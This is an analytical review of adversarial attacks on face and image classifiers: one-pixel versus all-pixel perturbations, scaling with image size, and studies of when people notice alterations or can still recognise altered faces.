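The proof for nonlinear classifiers requires the boundary to be nearly flat around the photograph, and flatter still as m gets smaller. For a single random direction in a face image, the boundary may bend no more sharply than a sphere whose radius is 161,000 times the distance r. Fawzi and colleagues could not easily measure curvature in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices of the boundaries. The slices looked almost flat except where the boundaries of different classes met. Franceschi and colleagues later tested random noise directly on VGG-19 with 200 ImageNet photographs, and their version of the √d rule also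 fitted well.

### What does the theory predict for one pixel and for all?

A checkerboard unrelated to the weights counts as one random direction, so it should need a size of about 180 × r. A single-pixel attack also follows one direction, but not a random one, because it runs along an axis of the image space. Su and colleagues describe a one-pixel attack on an image of n pixels as a search along n lines that cross at the original image, and a two-pixel attack as a search over the planes that contain pairs of those lines.

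The theorem extends to a single pixel only if the classifier doesn't depend unusually heavily on particular pixels. Franceschi and colleagues give the extreme counterexample of a classifier that uses only one pixel, so changing that pixel is the best attack. If the weights are random instead, a typical pixel needs a change of about 180 × r and the best pixel about 39 × r.

Dividing the size of each attack by these factors gives the distance it can typically overcome.

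| Perturbation | L2 | Size needed | Largest r it can typically overcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical pixel, changed by 128 | 128 | 180 × r | 0.7 |
| Best pixel, changed by 128 | 128 | 39 × r | 3 |
| Attack D | 8,230 | 180 × r | 46 |
| Attack F | 24,300 | 180 × r | 135 |
| Best direction, at the size of attack D | 8,230 | r | 8,230 |

Even an ideal single-pixel search would therefore succeed only on photographs that were already very close to the boundary. This fits the results for attack A, which lowered confidence but changed no names. The table is rough because it ignores the advantage of having 37 rivals and the fact that the photographs were enlarged before they reached the network. Attack D succeeded on a little under half of the faces, which suggests that a typical r is around 46. A change of that size, spread over the whole image in the best direction, would be only about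 a quarter of a grey level per pixel.

Franceschi and colleagues also added random noise to only the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs, which were a few pixels in some photographs and most of the image in others. In both cases, the L2 norm needed to change VGG-19's answer in 15% of attempts was mostly between half and twice √d × r, although some photographs with many white pixels tolerated more. At the same L2 norm, random noise thus did about as much damage on a few pixels as it did over most of the image. The team did not search for the most damaging pixels, and a single-pixel attack could gain an advantage by doing so.

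In another experiment, they reduced the colour depth of ImageNet photographs to find how large unaligned changes could be before VGG-19 changed its classification. With 3 bits, each colour channel has eight levels, and if these are evenly spaced, rounding alone can change a value by about 16 to 18. Most photographs kept their class after this kind of reduction. Changing every pixel is therefore not enough to mislead a network, though Attack D's changes were about two to four times as large as those from rounding.

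### Comparing one pixel, 30 pixels and all of them

The face experiment goes straight from two changed pixels to 32,256. Su and colleagues provide an intermediate point by comparing their results with those of two earlier attacks, for two networks on the original CIFAR-10 images. One of those attacks, LSA, is the greedy local search by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Success on Network in Network | Success on VGG |
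| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differential evolution | 1 (0.1%) | 35.2% | 31.4% |
| LSA | 30 to 33 (3%) | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1,024 (100%) | 93.7% | 90.9% |

Changing about 30 pixels instead of one nearly tripled the success rate. Changing all 1,024 did not raise it further, though the networks were more confident in their wrong answers (90% to 93%, instead of 72% to 77%). This suggests that an attacker who chooses pixels well needs to change only a small share of them.

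The attacks differ in method, in what the attacker can see and in how much each pixel may change, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra damage comes from changing more pixels. The table also gives little evidence about checkerboards, because its all-pixel attack is aligned. Su and colleagues' rates in the table are 35% and 31%, although they take the comparison to suggest that one pixel is enough for most natural images.

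Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because many tiny changes add up. Su and colleagues question this explanation because they found that changing one pixel can change the predicted class, so accumulation over many pixels might not be necessary to explain why small perturbations work.

Single-pixel attacks do show that some errors don't require many small changes to accumulate. But these attacks change the pixel by a large amount. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, their average change would be about 4 grey levels per value at the same L2 norm. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's answer with only 1 level per value, and accumulation remains the natural explanation for that result.

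In the linear model, a tiny change to every pixel works when the signs are right, and a large change to one pixel works when its weight is large or the image is already close to the boundary. If effects add up, attacks should also succeed more often with three or five pixels than with one, as Su and colleagues found.

Changes can also accumulate inside the network. Vargas and Su's propagation maps show that one changed pixel can become many small changes in later layers.

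### Why does one pixel matter less in a larger image?

In a larger image, each pixel contributes a smaller share of the total. Morshed and colleagues likewise write in their review of one-pixel attacks that the vulnerability is greater at low resolution because each pixel carries more meaning. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show how the effect should change with image size.

Before training, engineers usually set a network's weights at random, and they make the weights smaller if each unit has more inputs. Otherwise the signal would grow from layer to layer. With d inputs, a typical weight is proportional to 1/√d, which leads to three different results:

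- The effect of one pixel is proportional to 1/√d.
- An unaligned pattern has a typical effect proportional to √d × 1/√d, so it stays the same.
- An aligned pattern has an effect proportional to d × 1/√d = √d.

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that the effect of an aligned pattern would grow in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to √d because Goodfellow's group had not accounted for the shrinking weights. The table compares a CIFAR-10 thumbnail with two larger sizes, assuming the same change per pixel at every size.

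| Image | Effect of one pixel | Effect of an unaligned pattern | Effect of an aligned pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 by 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 168 by 192 (the faces) | 0.18 | 1 | 5.6 |
| 227 by 227 (ImageNet in Su and colleagues' test) | 0.14 | 1 | 7.1 |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved their result for many kinds of networks before training, but not for those with residual connections, such as ResNet. To test whether it still held after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained a similar network for each size. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same, but the sum of the gradient sizes grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became more vulnerable to an aligned attack. Training on attacked images weakened this dependence and could eventually remove it, but accuracy fell somewhat. The experiments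 didn't include single-pixel attacks, so only the theory supports the predicted fall for one pixel.

Attack results only partly follow the prediction. Su and colleagues had less success on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but the tests differed in more than image size. *Pixle* (2022) introduces an attack that rearranges pixels and also tests the same differential-evolution attack with five pixels. On CIFAR-10, the five-pixel attack succeeded on 64.7% of images with ResNet-18 and 84.5% with VGG11. With ResNet-50, it succeeded on 21.0% on TinyImageNet, a set of smaller images based on ImageNet, but 47.7% on ImageNet itself.

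Image size can't be the only factor, because the attack should then have done worst on ImageNet. The datasets also differ in the number of classes, and a network may be less sure of its answers on some datasets than on others. With more classes, there are more wrong answers that could score higher than the correct one, which may partly offset the weaker effect of each pixel in a larger image.

A few well-chosen pixels can also fool a classifier on a large image. Pixle fooled ResNet-18 on every CIFAR-10 image tested, changing an average of 27 pixels. On ImageNet, a version that moves one pixel at a time fooled ResNet-50 on 94.5% of images, changing an average of 29. The number of pixels hardly rose, but the average number of iterations went from 119 to 1,417, so in these tests the larger image mainly made the right pixels harder to find.

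## When do people notice that a face image was altered?

Alparslan and colleagues do not report testing whether viewers could tell that the face images had been altered. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues tested this on other photographs, using the four query-based attacks whose perturbation sizes are given above (NES, Bandits, SimBA and Square Attack).

The study used 500 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection. Both photographs in a pair showed the same person, and each attack altered one until a verification system stopped matching it to the other. The human test used paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker first saw an unaltered face and a heavily altered one, made with a limit of 50, and then judged ten faces, some altered and some not, as "altered", "not altered" or "could not tell".

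Eleven workers judged each image, and the majority answer became its label. Human accuracy is the share of images labeled correctly. Ten surveys with ten images each made a total of 100 images and 1,100 answers. The paper reports these totals per attack, but accuracies such as 47% and 61% make sense only if each setting had about 100 images. All the altered images came from successful attacks.

The table shows selected settings. The last column is the Wilson interval for 100 images.

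| Attack | Limit | Success rate | Human accuracy | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | 10 | 76.0% | 47% | 38% to 57% |
| NES | 20 | 99.8% | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| NES | 25 | 100% | 68% | 58% to 76% |
| NES | 50 | 100% | 82% | 73% to 88% |
| Bandits | 12 | 89.2% | 42% | 33% to 52% |
| Bandits | 20 | 99.8% | 54% | 44% to 63% |
| SimBA | 20 | 97.8% | 59% | 49% to 68% |
| Square Attack | 18 | 99.0% | 99% | 95% to 100% |
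| Square Attack | 20 | 99.8% | 97% | 92% to 99% |

Square Attack was by far the easiest to see, which is consistent with it using nearly all of the permitted change. With a larger limit on the size of its changes, NES succeeded more often, but people also noticed the changes more often.

### Did people notice the Bandits attack?

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no attack succeeded every time while escaping detection. For Bandits, this conclusion depends on a single pair of photographs, because the attack succeeded on 499 of 500 pairs (99.8%). Even 500 out of 500 would be compatible with a true rate of 99.2%. Human accuracy at the same setting was 54%, with a confidence interval that includes 50%, the level the researchers treat as guessing. On these figures, Bandits came about as close to full success without reliable detection as the experiment could measure. The researchers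 did not test Bandits with limits above 20.

Viewers may have noticed something. Across the limits of 16, 18 and 20, they labelled 170 of 300 Bandits images correctly, and guessing would give a result at least as far from 150 only about 2% of the time. This calculation assumes that guesses are right 50% of the time, which is doubtful because viewers could also answer "could not tell". The paper doesn't explain how it scored images for which most viewers chose that answer, or for which no answer had a majority. If those images counted as errors, accuracy could be close to 50% even if viewers did much better than chance whenever they gave a definite answer.

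Accuracy also combines altered and unaltered images, and the paper doesn't give the split. The next table assumes 50 of each and shows three imaginary groups of viewers who would all score 54%.

| Viewers | Altered images they call altered | Unaltered images they call unaltered | "Could not tell" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious | 44 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0 |
| Trusting | 10 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 0 |
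| Cautious | 27 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 20 |

These three groups would flag altered portraits at very different rates. The suspicious viewers would flag almost all of them, along with most unaltered portraits. The trusting viewers would flag one in five altered portraits. Separate figures for altered and unaltered images would have shown which group the real viewers resembled. An accuracy of 99% doesn't have this ambiguity, because viewers can reach it only by getting both kinds of image right.

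The heavily altered example at the start showed the workers what to look for, so they probably noticed more than someone scrolling through a friend's photographs would. But it may also have led them to expect strong grain and to judge faintly altered images to be unaltered.

Majority voting hides disagreement too. An image counts as unnoticed even if four of the eleven workers, more than a third, spot the alteration. If each worker has a 60% chance of being right about an image, the majority will be right about 75% of the time.

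### How well do L2 and structural similarity predict noticing?

Researchers often report structural similarity (SSIM) alongside a norm, because its designers intended it to follow human judgements of image quality. It compares small windows of two images, x and y, by brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (2σₓσᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) × (σₓᵧ + C₃)/(σₓσᵧ + C₃)

Here μ is the average pixel value in the window, σ is the standard deviation and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which measures how closely the two patterns vary together. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by values near 0. Identical images score 1. Structural dissimilarity, or DSSIM, reverses the scale, so larger values mean a greater difference.

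In the face experiment, DSSIM rose almost in a straight line with the average L2 norm, so it added little information beyond L2. Neither measure predicted human accuracy well for the fainter alterations. SimBA with a limit of 12 had an average L2 of 3.5 and a DSSIM of 0.010, and human accuracy was 56%. Bandits with a limit of 20 had nearly twice the L2 (6.7) and more than three times the DSSIM (0.033), but accuracy was 54%.

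Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that neither measure relates linearly to what people notice. But in their table, the correlation between average L2 and human accuracy across all 24 settings is about 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Much of this comes from Square Attack at limits of 16 and above, where the changes were large and nearly everyone saw them. Without those three settings, the correlation falls to about 0.65, and some of the remaining scatter is sampling error. L2 can therefore separate obvious alterations from faint ones, but it predicts poorly which faint ones people will notice.

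L2 ignores where the changes are and what surrounds them, while SSIM takes the surroundings into account. Suppose an attack adds grain with a standard deviation of 45 to a smooth cheek, where pixel values vary with a standard deviation of 5. Ignoring the constants, the SSIM of that patch is about 0.02. In hair with a standard deviation of 40, the same grain gives about 0.61. But SSIM doesn't account for what a picture shows. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph. The result had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original, while a noisy copy with the faces unswapped scored only 0.87.

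### At what size do people first notice a change?

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured the smallest change that viewers could see in photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step, could step back to the original at any time, and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. Four extra trials contained a sudden, obvious change, and the researchers excluded participants who missed it or responded at the wrong step, leaving 42 of 68 in the analysis.

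The aim was to test every norm of the same family at once. The p-norm of a perturbation is

‖d‖ₚ = (|d₁|^p + |d₂|^p + … + |dₙ|^p)^(1/p)

The L2 norm is the Lp norm with p = 2. If a perturbation changes s values by the same amount a, its Lp norm is a × s^(1/p). If an Lp norm predicts when people notice a perturbation, two perturbations that change the same number of values should become noticeable at the same a, whatever p is. For example, changing only the red in 288 pixels should become noticeable at the same a as changing all three colours in 96 pixels, because both change 288 values.

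| Photograph | Perturbation | Median change when first noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | Red in 288 scattered pixels | 62 |
| Cat | Red in 288 pixels around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | Red in 288 scattered pixels | 57.5 |
| Panda | All colours in 96 scattered pixels | 31 |
| Panda | All colours in a block of 101 by 101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | All colours in every pixel | 9.5 |

Both comparisons with 288 values contradict the prediction, so no p-norm can exactly measure how noticeable a change is. People spotted changes around the eyes much sooner than scattered ones. Even more surprisingly, the last two rows show that viewers needed a larger change to notice an alteration to the whole picture than to a block in the middle. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the block stood out against the black-and-white panda.

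The arrangement of an all-pixel perturbation also affected how large it had to be before viewers noticed it. The whole-image perturbation raised every dark value and lowered every bright one, which mainly reduced contrast. For the macaw, viewers noticed this at a median L2 of about 4,402, or 8.5 levels per colour value. They noticed the pattern from the white-box attack PGD at about a quarter of that, an L2 of about 1,049, or about 2 levels per value.

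Attack D on the 38 faces changed every pixel by 30 to 60 levels. These changes are several times larger than either figure for the macaw, though the animal photographs and the patterns differ too much for an exact comparison. A viewer flipping between the original and altered faces would almost certainly notice the change.

The 3-norm came closest to the human judgements of all the measures Sen and colleagues tried, though it still left a lot of variation unexplained. It gives more weight than L2 to large changes in a few pixels. Attack D is 64 times as large as changing one pixel by 128 when measured by L2, but only about 12 times as large when measured by the 3-norm.

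### Do small norms keep the picture's meaning?

Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people what small images showed. The task tested whether people could still recognise the content, not whether they noticed a change. Each participant labelled 25 images from one of three sets: unaltered images, images from attacks meant to fool only a classifier, and images with changes of similar size meant to fool people as well.

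| Measure and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Aimed at the classifier | Aimed at people too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0, MNIST digits | About 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% correct | 97% correct | 3% correct |
| L2, CIFAR-10 photographs | About 1,530 | 93% correct | 89% correct | 57% correct |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 photographs | About 26 | 91% correct | 79% correct | 36% correct |

For the digits, a member of the team edited each image by hand, changing as few pixels as possible until it looked like a different digit. These edits changed slightly fewer pixels on average than the automatic attack (4.5% against 4.9%), but almost nobody who saw them gave the original answer. Changing only a few pixels therefore doesn't guarantee that people will still see the same thing in an image.

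The third set was deliberately unfavourable to the norms, and Sharif and colleagues stress that published attacks might still produce images that look unchanged. Even so, the L-infinity result is a reason for caution, because people made significantly more mistakes on the second set than on unaltered images, although the attack tried to keep the images looking similar.

People can guide the search for an altered image. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) compares attacks guided by a norm with attacks guided by viewers' judgements of similarity. Using viewers' judgements suits a small experiment better than a tool for protecting millions of photographs.

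### What do people think of face-cloaking tools?

A face-cloaking tool alters photographs before their owner posts them, so that face recognition fails on them. *Fawkes* (2020) introduced a well-known one, which limits its changes with a similarity measure so that the cloaked picture should look like the original. *Oriole* (2021) disputes how well this works. It reports that the changes were imperceptible on the small photographs of a standard collection but plain to see on 54 high-quality pictures, each with over 300 times as many pixels. One boy's face had gained wrinkles, shadows and irregular purple spots. The researchers inspected the pictures themselves and did not use independent viewers.

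*Face-Off* (2020) describes another cloaking tool and reports studies of whether people would post the altered images. In the first study, 167 people rated portraits and 163 rated pictures in which the face was a small part of the scene. Each person saw 20 images, with the perturbation amplified by a factor between 1.4 and 2.4. About 40% of the portrait group were willing to post at least one image. For the wider scenes, most people were willing to post the images at every strength except the highest. One participant saw no difference between the images and wondered whether the survey was repeating the same one.

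In the second study, 93 people uploaded pictures of their choice and judged the altered versions. Nearly all of those who cared strongly about privacy would have posted the altered pictures at any perturbation strength. The others became less willing as the perturbation grew.

People who are willing to post an altered portrait may still notice the grain and accept it for the sake of privacy. The strengths used in the portrait study also gave little protection in a harder test from the same paper. At an amplification of 1.8, three commercial services still listed the right person among their top three matches in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the service and settings. At 5.0, they did so in 8% to 58% of cases, but that amplification is more than twice the highest one the portrait viewers rated.

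### Recent studies with viewers

Newer work still has this problem. *A Survey on Facial Image Privacy Preservation in Cloud-Based Services* (2025) reports that protective perturbations often degrade image quality, and calls for tools that don't spoil the picture for users. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) still formalises perturbation-based protection as a limit on a p-norm, an approach the viewer studies had questioned years earlier.

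In the 2026 study by Lagogiannis and colleagues, each participant saw the original and altered photographs side by side and rated one of seven versions. About 45 people rated each version in each of two rounds. Photographs altered with LowKey, a cloaking tool, were closest to the original by the usual similarity measures, but participants rated them among the least acceptable. The most acceptable of the altered versions used Moon, a black-and-white filter, and differed most from the original.

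The questionnaire had eight statements, and only one was about whether the changes were immediately noticeable. Others were about whether the person looked less human or whether friends would ask about the photograph, so the overall score can't be used to measure how noticeable the changes were. The participants also judged strangers' faces, and people may be more critical of changes to their own.

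*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) tested noticing more directly, for an attack on software that swaps one face for another. All participants used the same 27-inch monitor in the same room, which avoided the screen differences of online surveys. Each rated 25 original images and 75 images altered by three attacks on a scale from 1 to 5. The new attack, which alters the lighting, was less noticeable than the other two. As in the earlier face experiment, participants first practised on images with obvious noise. The scale also combined visibility with loss of quality, so a low score could mean that people missed a change or that they saw it and didn't mind.

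### Can anyone see a single changed pixel?

Su and colleagues used the number of changed pixels to estimate how visible their one-pixel attack was. They avoided norms such as L2 because these measure perception poorly, but a count of changed pixels is itself the L0 norm, and it ignores how strong each change is. Their changes averaged about half the brightness scale or more. They report no tests with viewers. They circled the changed pixels in red in their printed ImageNet examples, evidently because they expected readers to have trouble finding them.

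Sen and colleagues tested single-pixel changes on photographs of animals rather than faces. One perturbation changed the red value of the centre pixel by up to 128, and another did the same to a random pixel. Many of the 42 participants never noticed the change and gave up, even though they knew that something was changing and could return to the original as often as they liked.

A changed pixel would be easier to spot in a greyscale image, because all three colour values change together. The 3-norm gives a rough idea of how much easier. For the six perturbations of the cat and the panda in the table above, the median 3-norm at which people noticed ranged from about 190 to 610. Changing one red value by 128 gives a 3-norm of 128, well below that range, while changing all three values of a pixel by 128 gives about 185, at its lower edge. Some people who are looking for a changed pixel in a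 greyscale portrait may therefore see it, but this is an extrapolation from a measure that fits only loosely.

People are more likely to notice sparse attacks that change more pixels. The 96 scattered pixels changed on the panda made up about 0.1% of the image, and half of the viewers noticed them by the time each value had changed by 31. People would probably notice 50 or 200 changed pixels in a photograph of similar size if the attack had no limit on how much it could change each one, at least when they saw the photograph next to the original.

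**Display size.** Whether one dot is visible depends first on how large it looks. The angle it covers at the eye, in minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree), is roughly

angle = 3,438 × width of the dot / viewing distance

People with normal vision can make out detail about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) across. Suppose someone views a picture 10 centimetres wide from 50 centimetres away. If it is a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, which is 32 pixels wide, each pixel is about 3 millimetres wide and covers 21 arcminutes, so a changed pixel is an obvious square. If it is one of the 168-pixel-wide face images, each pixel covers about 4 arcminutes, and a changed one looks like a small speck. On a sharp phone screen that shows each image pixel as one screen pixel, a changed pixel covers less than an arcminute at a normal reading distance, so the eye blends it with its neighbours and only strong contrast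 would make it noticeable. Enlarging the picture makes the changed pixel bigger, but software that smooths the image as it enlarges will also soften it.

**Local contrast.** A pixel at 200 stands out among neighbours at 72 but can disappear among strands of hair that range from 40 to 220. Some attacks therefore concentrate their changes on pixels where people should be less sensitive to them. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) weights each pixel's change by an estimate of that sensitivity and reports that MNIST digits, with their flat backgrounds, are harder to alter discreetly than CIFAR-10 photographs. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is weak. The paper's printed distances are smaller for MNIST than for CIFAR-10 (44.78 against 51.98 for its own attack), which contradicts its text.

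**Skin texture.** A changed pixel would be easier to see on smooth, evenly lit skin than among freckles, stubble or pores. In the face experiment, Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues had the impression that alterations were easier to see on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin, though they did not measure this, and their attacks changed far more than one pixel. A viewer might also mistake a dark pixel on a cheek for a mole, or a bright one in the eye for a reflection, and so see the changed pixel without noticing that the photograph had been altered.

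## When can people no longer tell whose face it is?

Alparslan and colleagues wanted changes that mislead the classifier but leave the face identifiable. In their preliminary trials, uniform shifts often washed out or darkened the face beyond recognition by the time the classifier failed. With the checkerboard, they could still identify most of the faces when the classifier failed. They judged the pictures themselves, knowing the originals, and did not test other viewers.

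Alparslan and colleagues use stronger wording as the changes get larger. "Most" refers to the trials, in which about half of the faces needed a change of 30 or less. For attack F, which changed every pixel by 120 to 150, they call the faces "fairly clearly identifiable" in the abstract and "clearly recognizable" in the text. In the conclusion, they write that the faces from all their attacks were "always still identifiable".

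They also describe the altered face as recognisably the same person as in the original image. That comparison is easy because two versions of one photograph share the pose, lighting and hairline, so a viewer can match them without recognising the face.

### Why does a uniform shift destroy more of the face?

Suppose the program clips values at 0 and 255, and every change is exactly 135, the middle of attack F's range. Raising every pixel by 135 turns all values of 120 or more white, and lowering them by the same amount turns all values of 135 or less black. Either way, about half of the brightness scale becomes a single shade.

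With alternating signs, half of the pixels get brighter and half get darker. The table shows the effect on small patches of even brightness, and its last two columns give the average of neighbouring pixels.

| Original value | All raised by 135 | All lowered by 135 | Average, alternating by 135 | Average, alternating by 45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 175 | 0 | 87.5 | 42.5 |
| 80 | 215 | 0 | 107.5 | 80 |
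| 120 | 255 | 0 | 127.5 | 120 |
| 160 | 255 | 25 | 140 | 160 |
| 200 | 255 | 65 | 160 | 200 |
| 240 | 255 | 105 | 180 | 225 |

Adding 135 to every pixel makes patches with brightness 160 and 200 equally white. If the change instead alternates between +135 and −135 from pixel to pixel, the patches' averages still differ by 20, half the original difference. The raised pixels preserve differences between dark shades and the lowered pixels preserve differences between light ones, so only values between 120 and 135 merge completely. The broad pattern of the face therefore remains at about half its original contrast, under heavy grain.

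With an alternating change of 45, the middle of attack D's range, the averages don't change at all for values from 45 to 210.

Alparslan and colleagues don't give the sizes of the uniform shifts that made the faces unrecognisable, but they must have been large. A uniform shift of 30 turns a pixel white only if its value was already at least 225, and most of an evenly lit face would be darker than that. The unrecognisable pictures probably show people whom the classifier kept naming correctly until the shift was very large.

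### What if the values wrapped around?

Alparslan and colleagues don't state whether the all-pixel attacks clip values or wrap them around, as their single-pixel attacks do. The two methods give very different results at the size of attack F. The next table shows the two values that alternate across a patch after a change of 135, assuming that a wrapped scale starts again after 255.

| Original value | With clipping | With wrapping |
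| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 215 and 0 | 215 and 201 |
| 127 | 255 and 0 | 6 and 248 |
| 160 | 255 and 25 | 39 and 25 |

If pixel values wrapped around at the ends of the scale, adding 135 and subtracting 135 would give almost the same value, because 135 is close to half the scale. Wrapping would therefore remove most of the grain, but it would make the dark parts of the face light and the light parts dark, with a false edge wherever the brightness crosses the middle of the scale.

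The result would look somewhat like a photographic negative, and people find faces harder to recognise in negatives. *How robust is familiar face recognition?* lists this "contrast negation effect" among the basic signatures of face processing, for both familiar and unfamiliar faces.

Clipping seems more likely than wrapping, because Alparslan and colleagues write that the faces became grainier as the changes grew. With wrapping, attack F would have produced less grain than attack D over most of the face.

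### Which details carry a person's identity?

The averages in the first table matter because people recognise faces mainly from details of moderate size. Researchers measure the size of details by spatial frequency, in cycles per face width. One cycle is a light band plus a dark band, so 10 cycles per face width means 20 bands, each about 7 millimetres wide on a face 14 centimetres wide.

To find out which frequencies people use, researchers add noise that contains only a narrow range of them. If noise at some frequency makes faces much harder to recognise, people were relying on details of that size. Nasanen (1999), in *Spatial frequency bandwidth used in the recognition of facial images*, found the greatest sensitivity at 8 to 13 cycles, within a band just under two octaves (doublings of frequency) wide. *Spatial frequency tuning of upright and inverted face identification* reports a somewhat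 lower band, centred on about 7 cycles and 1.5 octaves wide, which is roughly 4 to 12 cycles.

Vida and Maurer (2015), in *A comparison of spatial frequency tuning for judgments of eye gaze*, also measured how well people use the information available. Four young adults learned to tell two male faces apart and, separately, two female faces. They then did the same task with noise centred on one of ten frequencies, from 2.8 to 64 cycles. The face's contrast fell after three correct answers in a row and rose after one error. This staircase procedure settles on the contrast at which a viewer is right 79% of the time.

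Noise did the most harm at 14.3 cycles for the female faces and 15.7 for the male ones. Vida and Maurer then ran the task on an ideal observer, a simulation that makes the best possible use of every pixel. Human efficiency is the ratio of the contrast energies that the simulation and the person need. For the same image size, this reduces to

efficiency = (contrast the ideal observer needs / contrast the person needs)²

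A viewer who needs 100 times as much contrast as the simulated ideal observer has an efficiency of 1 in 10,000. By this measure, frequencies from 2.8 to about 16 cycles were about equally important to viewers, and importance fell steeply above that. The higher frequencies held more information for the ideal observer, but viewers made little use of it.

If a classifier uses that fine detail, a fine pattern could mislead it without hiding the face from people. But Vida and Maurer did not test classifiers, and the usefulness of fine detail depends on the task. *Preferred Spatial Frequencies for Human Face Processing* describes a computer analysis in which different people's faces were easiest to separate at about 16 cycles, close to the human range. The ideal observer had only two people to separate and was given their exact pictures, so it could use tiny differences that might not appear in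 another photograph of the same person.

### Where does the checkerboard fall?

A checkerboard completes one cycle every two pixels. If the face fills a photograph 168 pixels wide, that is 84 cycles across the face, more than five times the highest frequency that mattered much for identity in Vida and Maurer's experiment. Vertical stripes would also have 84 cycles if the program produced them instead.

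The random part of the attack does reach the frequencies that carry identity, but only weakly. Independent random changes spread evenly over all frequencies, and the share that falls between 8 and 16 cycles is

π × (16² − 8²) / 168² ≈ 2.1%

In attack F, the size of each change varies by up to 15 around 135, which gives a standard deviation of about 8.7 grey levels. Only about 1.3 grey levels of that variation (8.7 × √0.021) fall between 8 and 16 cycles. If each pixel had instead gone up or down by 135 at random, about 20 grey levels would fall in that range. These estimates ignore clipping, but they suggest that the regular alternation keeps the face recognizable, and that random noise of the same size would hide it much better.

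Fine patterns can still interfere with coarser ones. *Depth Structure from Asymmetric Shading Supports Face Discrimination* describes a demonstration by Harmon and Julesz, who turned portraits into coarse blocks until nobody could recognise them. Blurring the blocks made recognition easier because it removed the sharp edges that had masked the face. Those edges have frequencies close to the ones that carry identity. A one-pixel checkerboard should mask the face less because its frequency is much further away. Vida and Maurer's results are consistent with this, as their highest band of noise, centred on 64 cycles and reaching to about 110, did less harm than noise near 15 cycles.

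Stepping back from the picture has much the same effect as blurring it. If the face image is 10 centimetres wide on a screen, each pixel spans one arcminute, about the limit of normal vision, from roughly two metres away. Viewers closer than that have to make out the face through the visible grain.

No single band of spatial frequencies is necessary for recognising a face. Harmon and Julesz suggested that 2.5 cycles per face width are enough to identify one. But in *The role of high spatial frequencies in face perception* (2013), viewers recognised faces containing only frequencies up to 5 cycles much less accurately than faces containing only those above 5. With the split at 8 cycles, the lower and higher frequencies were almost equally useful. Some of the disagreement probably comes from how many faces a viewer has to choose between and how similar those faces are.

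### How well do people match pixelated faces?

Matching tests, in which viewers decide whether two photographs show the same person, come closer to the question of identifiability. In *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025), 100 participants compared a clear police photograph with one of lower resolution, using 320 pairs in all. The researchers varied the resolution, measured in pixels between the pupils, from 30 down to 5. The paper also reviews earlier tests, three of which appear in the table. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

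| Test | Photographs | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glasgow Face Matching Test | Both clear, taken in one session with different cameras | 89.9% |
| Kent Face Matching Test | Both clear, taken months apart | 66% |
| Bindemann and colleagues | One clear, one reduced to 8, 14 or 20 pixels across the face | 48% to 66% on pairs of the same person |
| Merino and colleagues | One clear, one with 10 pixels between the pupils | 50.7% |
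| Merino and colleagues | One clear, one with 5 pixels between the pupils | 35.9% |

People make many mistakes when matching strangers' faces, even when both photographs are clear. If viewers scored 66% on faces from attack F, the attack might have hidden whose faces they were or made no difference. We could find out which only by comparing that score with one for the same faces without the attack.

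The last result is worse than guessing, which is possible because Merino and colleagues chose difficult pairs. If two strangers look alike, or one person looks different in two photographs, people with only a blurry impression of the faces can be wrong more than half the time.

Resolution converts roughly into spatial frequency. The pupils are a little under half a face width apart, so 10 pixels between them means about 22 pixels across the face. Each cycle needs at least two pixels, so the image can't show detail finer than about 11 cycles across the face. Accuracy therefore fell to the level of guessing when part of the frequency range that matters most for identity was gone.

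The checkerboard removes far less. Averaging every block of two by two pixels would cancel most of the grain and leave a face 84 pixels wide, with about 38 pixels between the pupils. That is more than in the clearest of the reduced photographs Merino and colleagues used. But the contrast would be lower, and people looking at the altered photograph see it without the averaging.

Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues (2016) found in *Enhancing CCTV* that pixelation made people less accurate at matching faces and also lowered the accuracy of two computer methods, one of them a commercial app. Averaging several pixelated photographs of the same person improved accuracy in every case.

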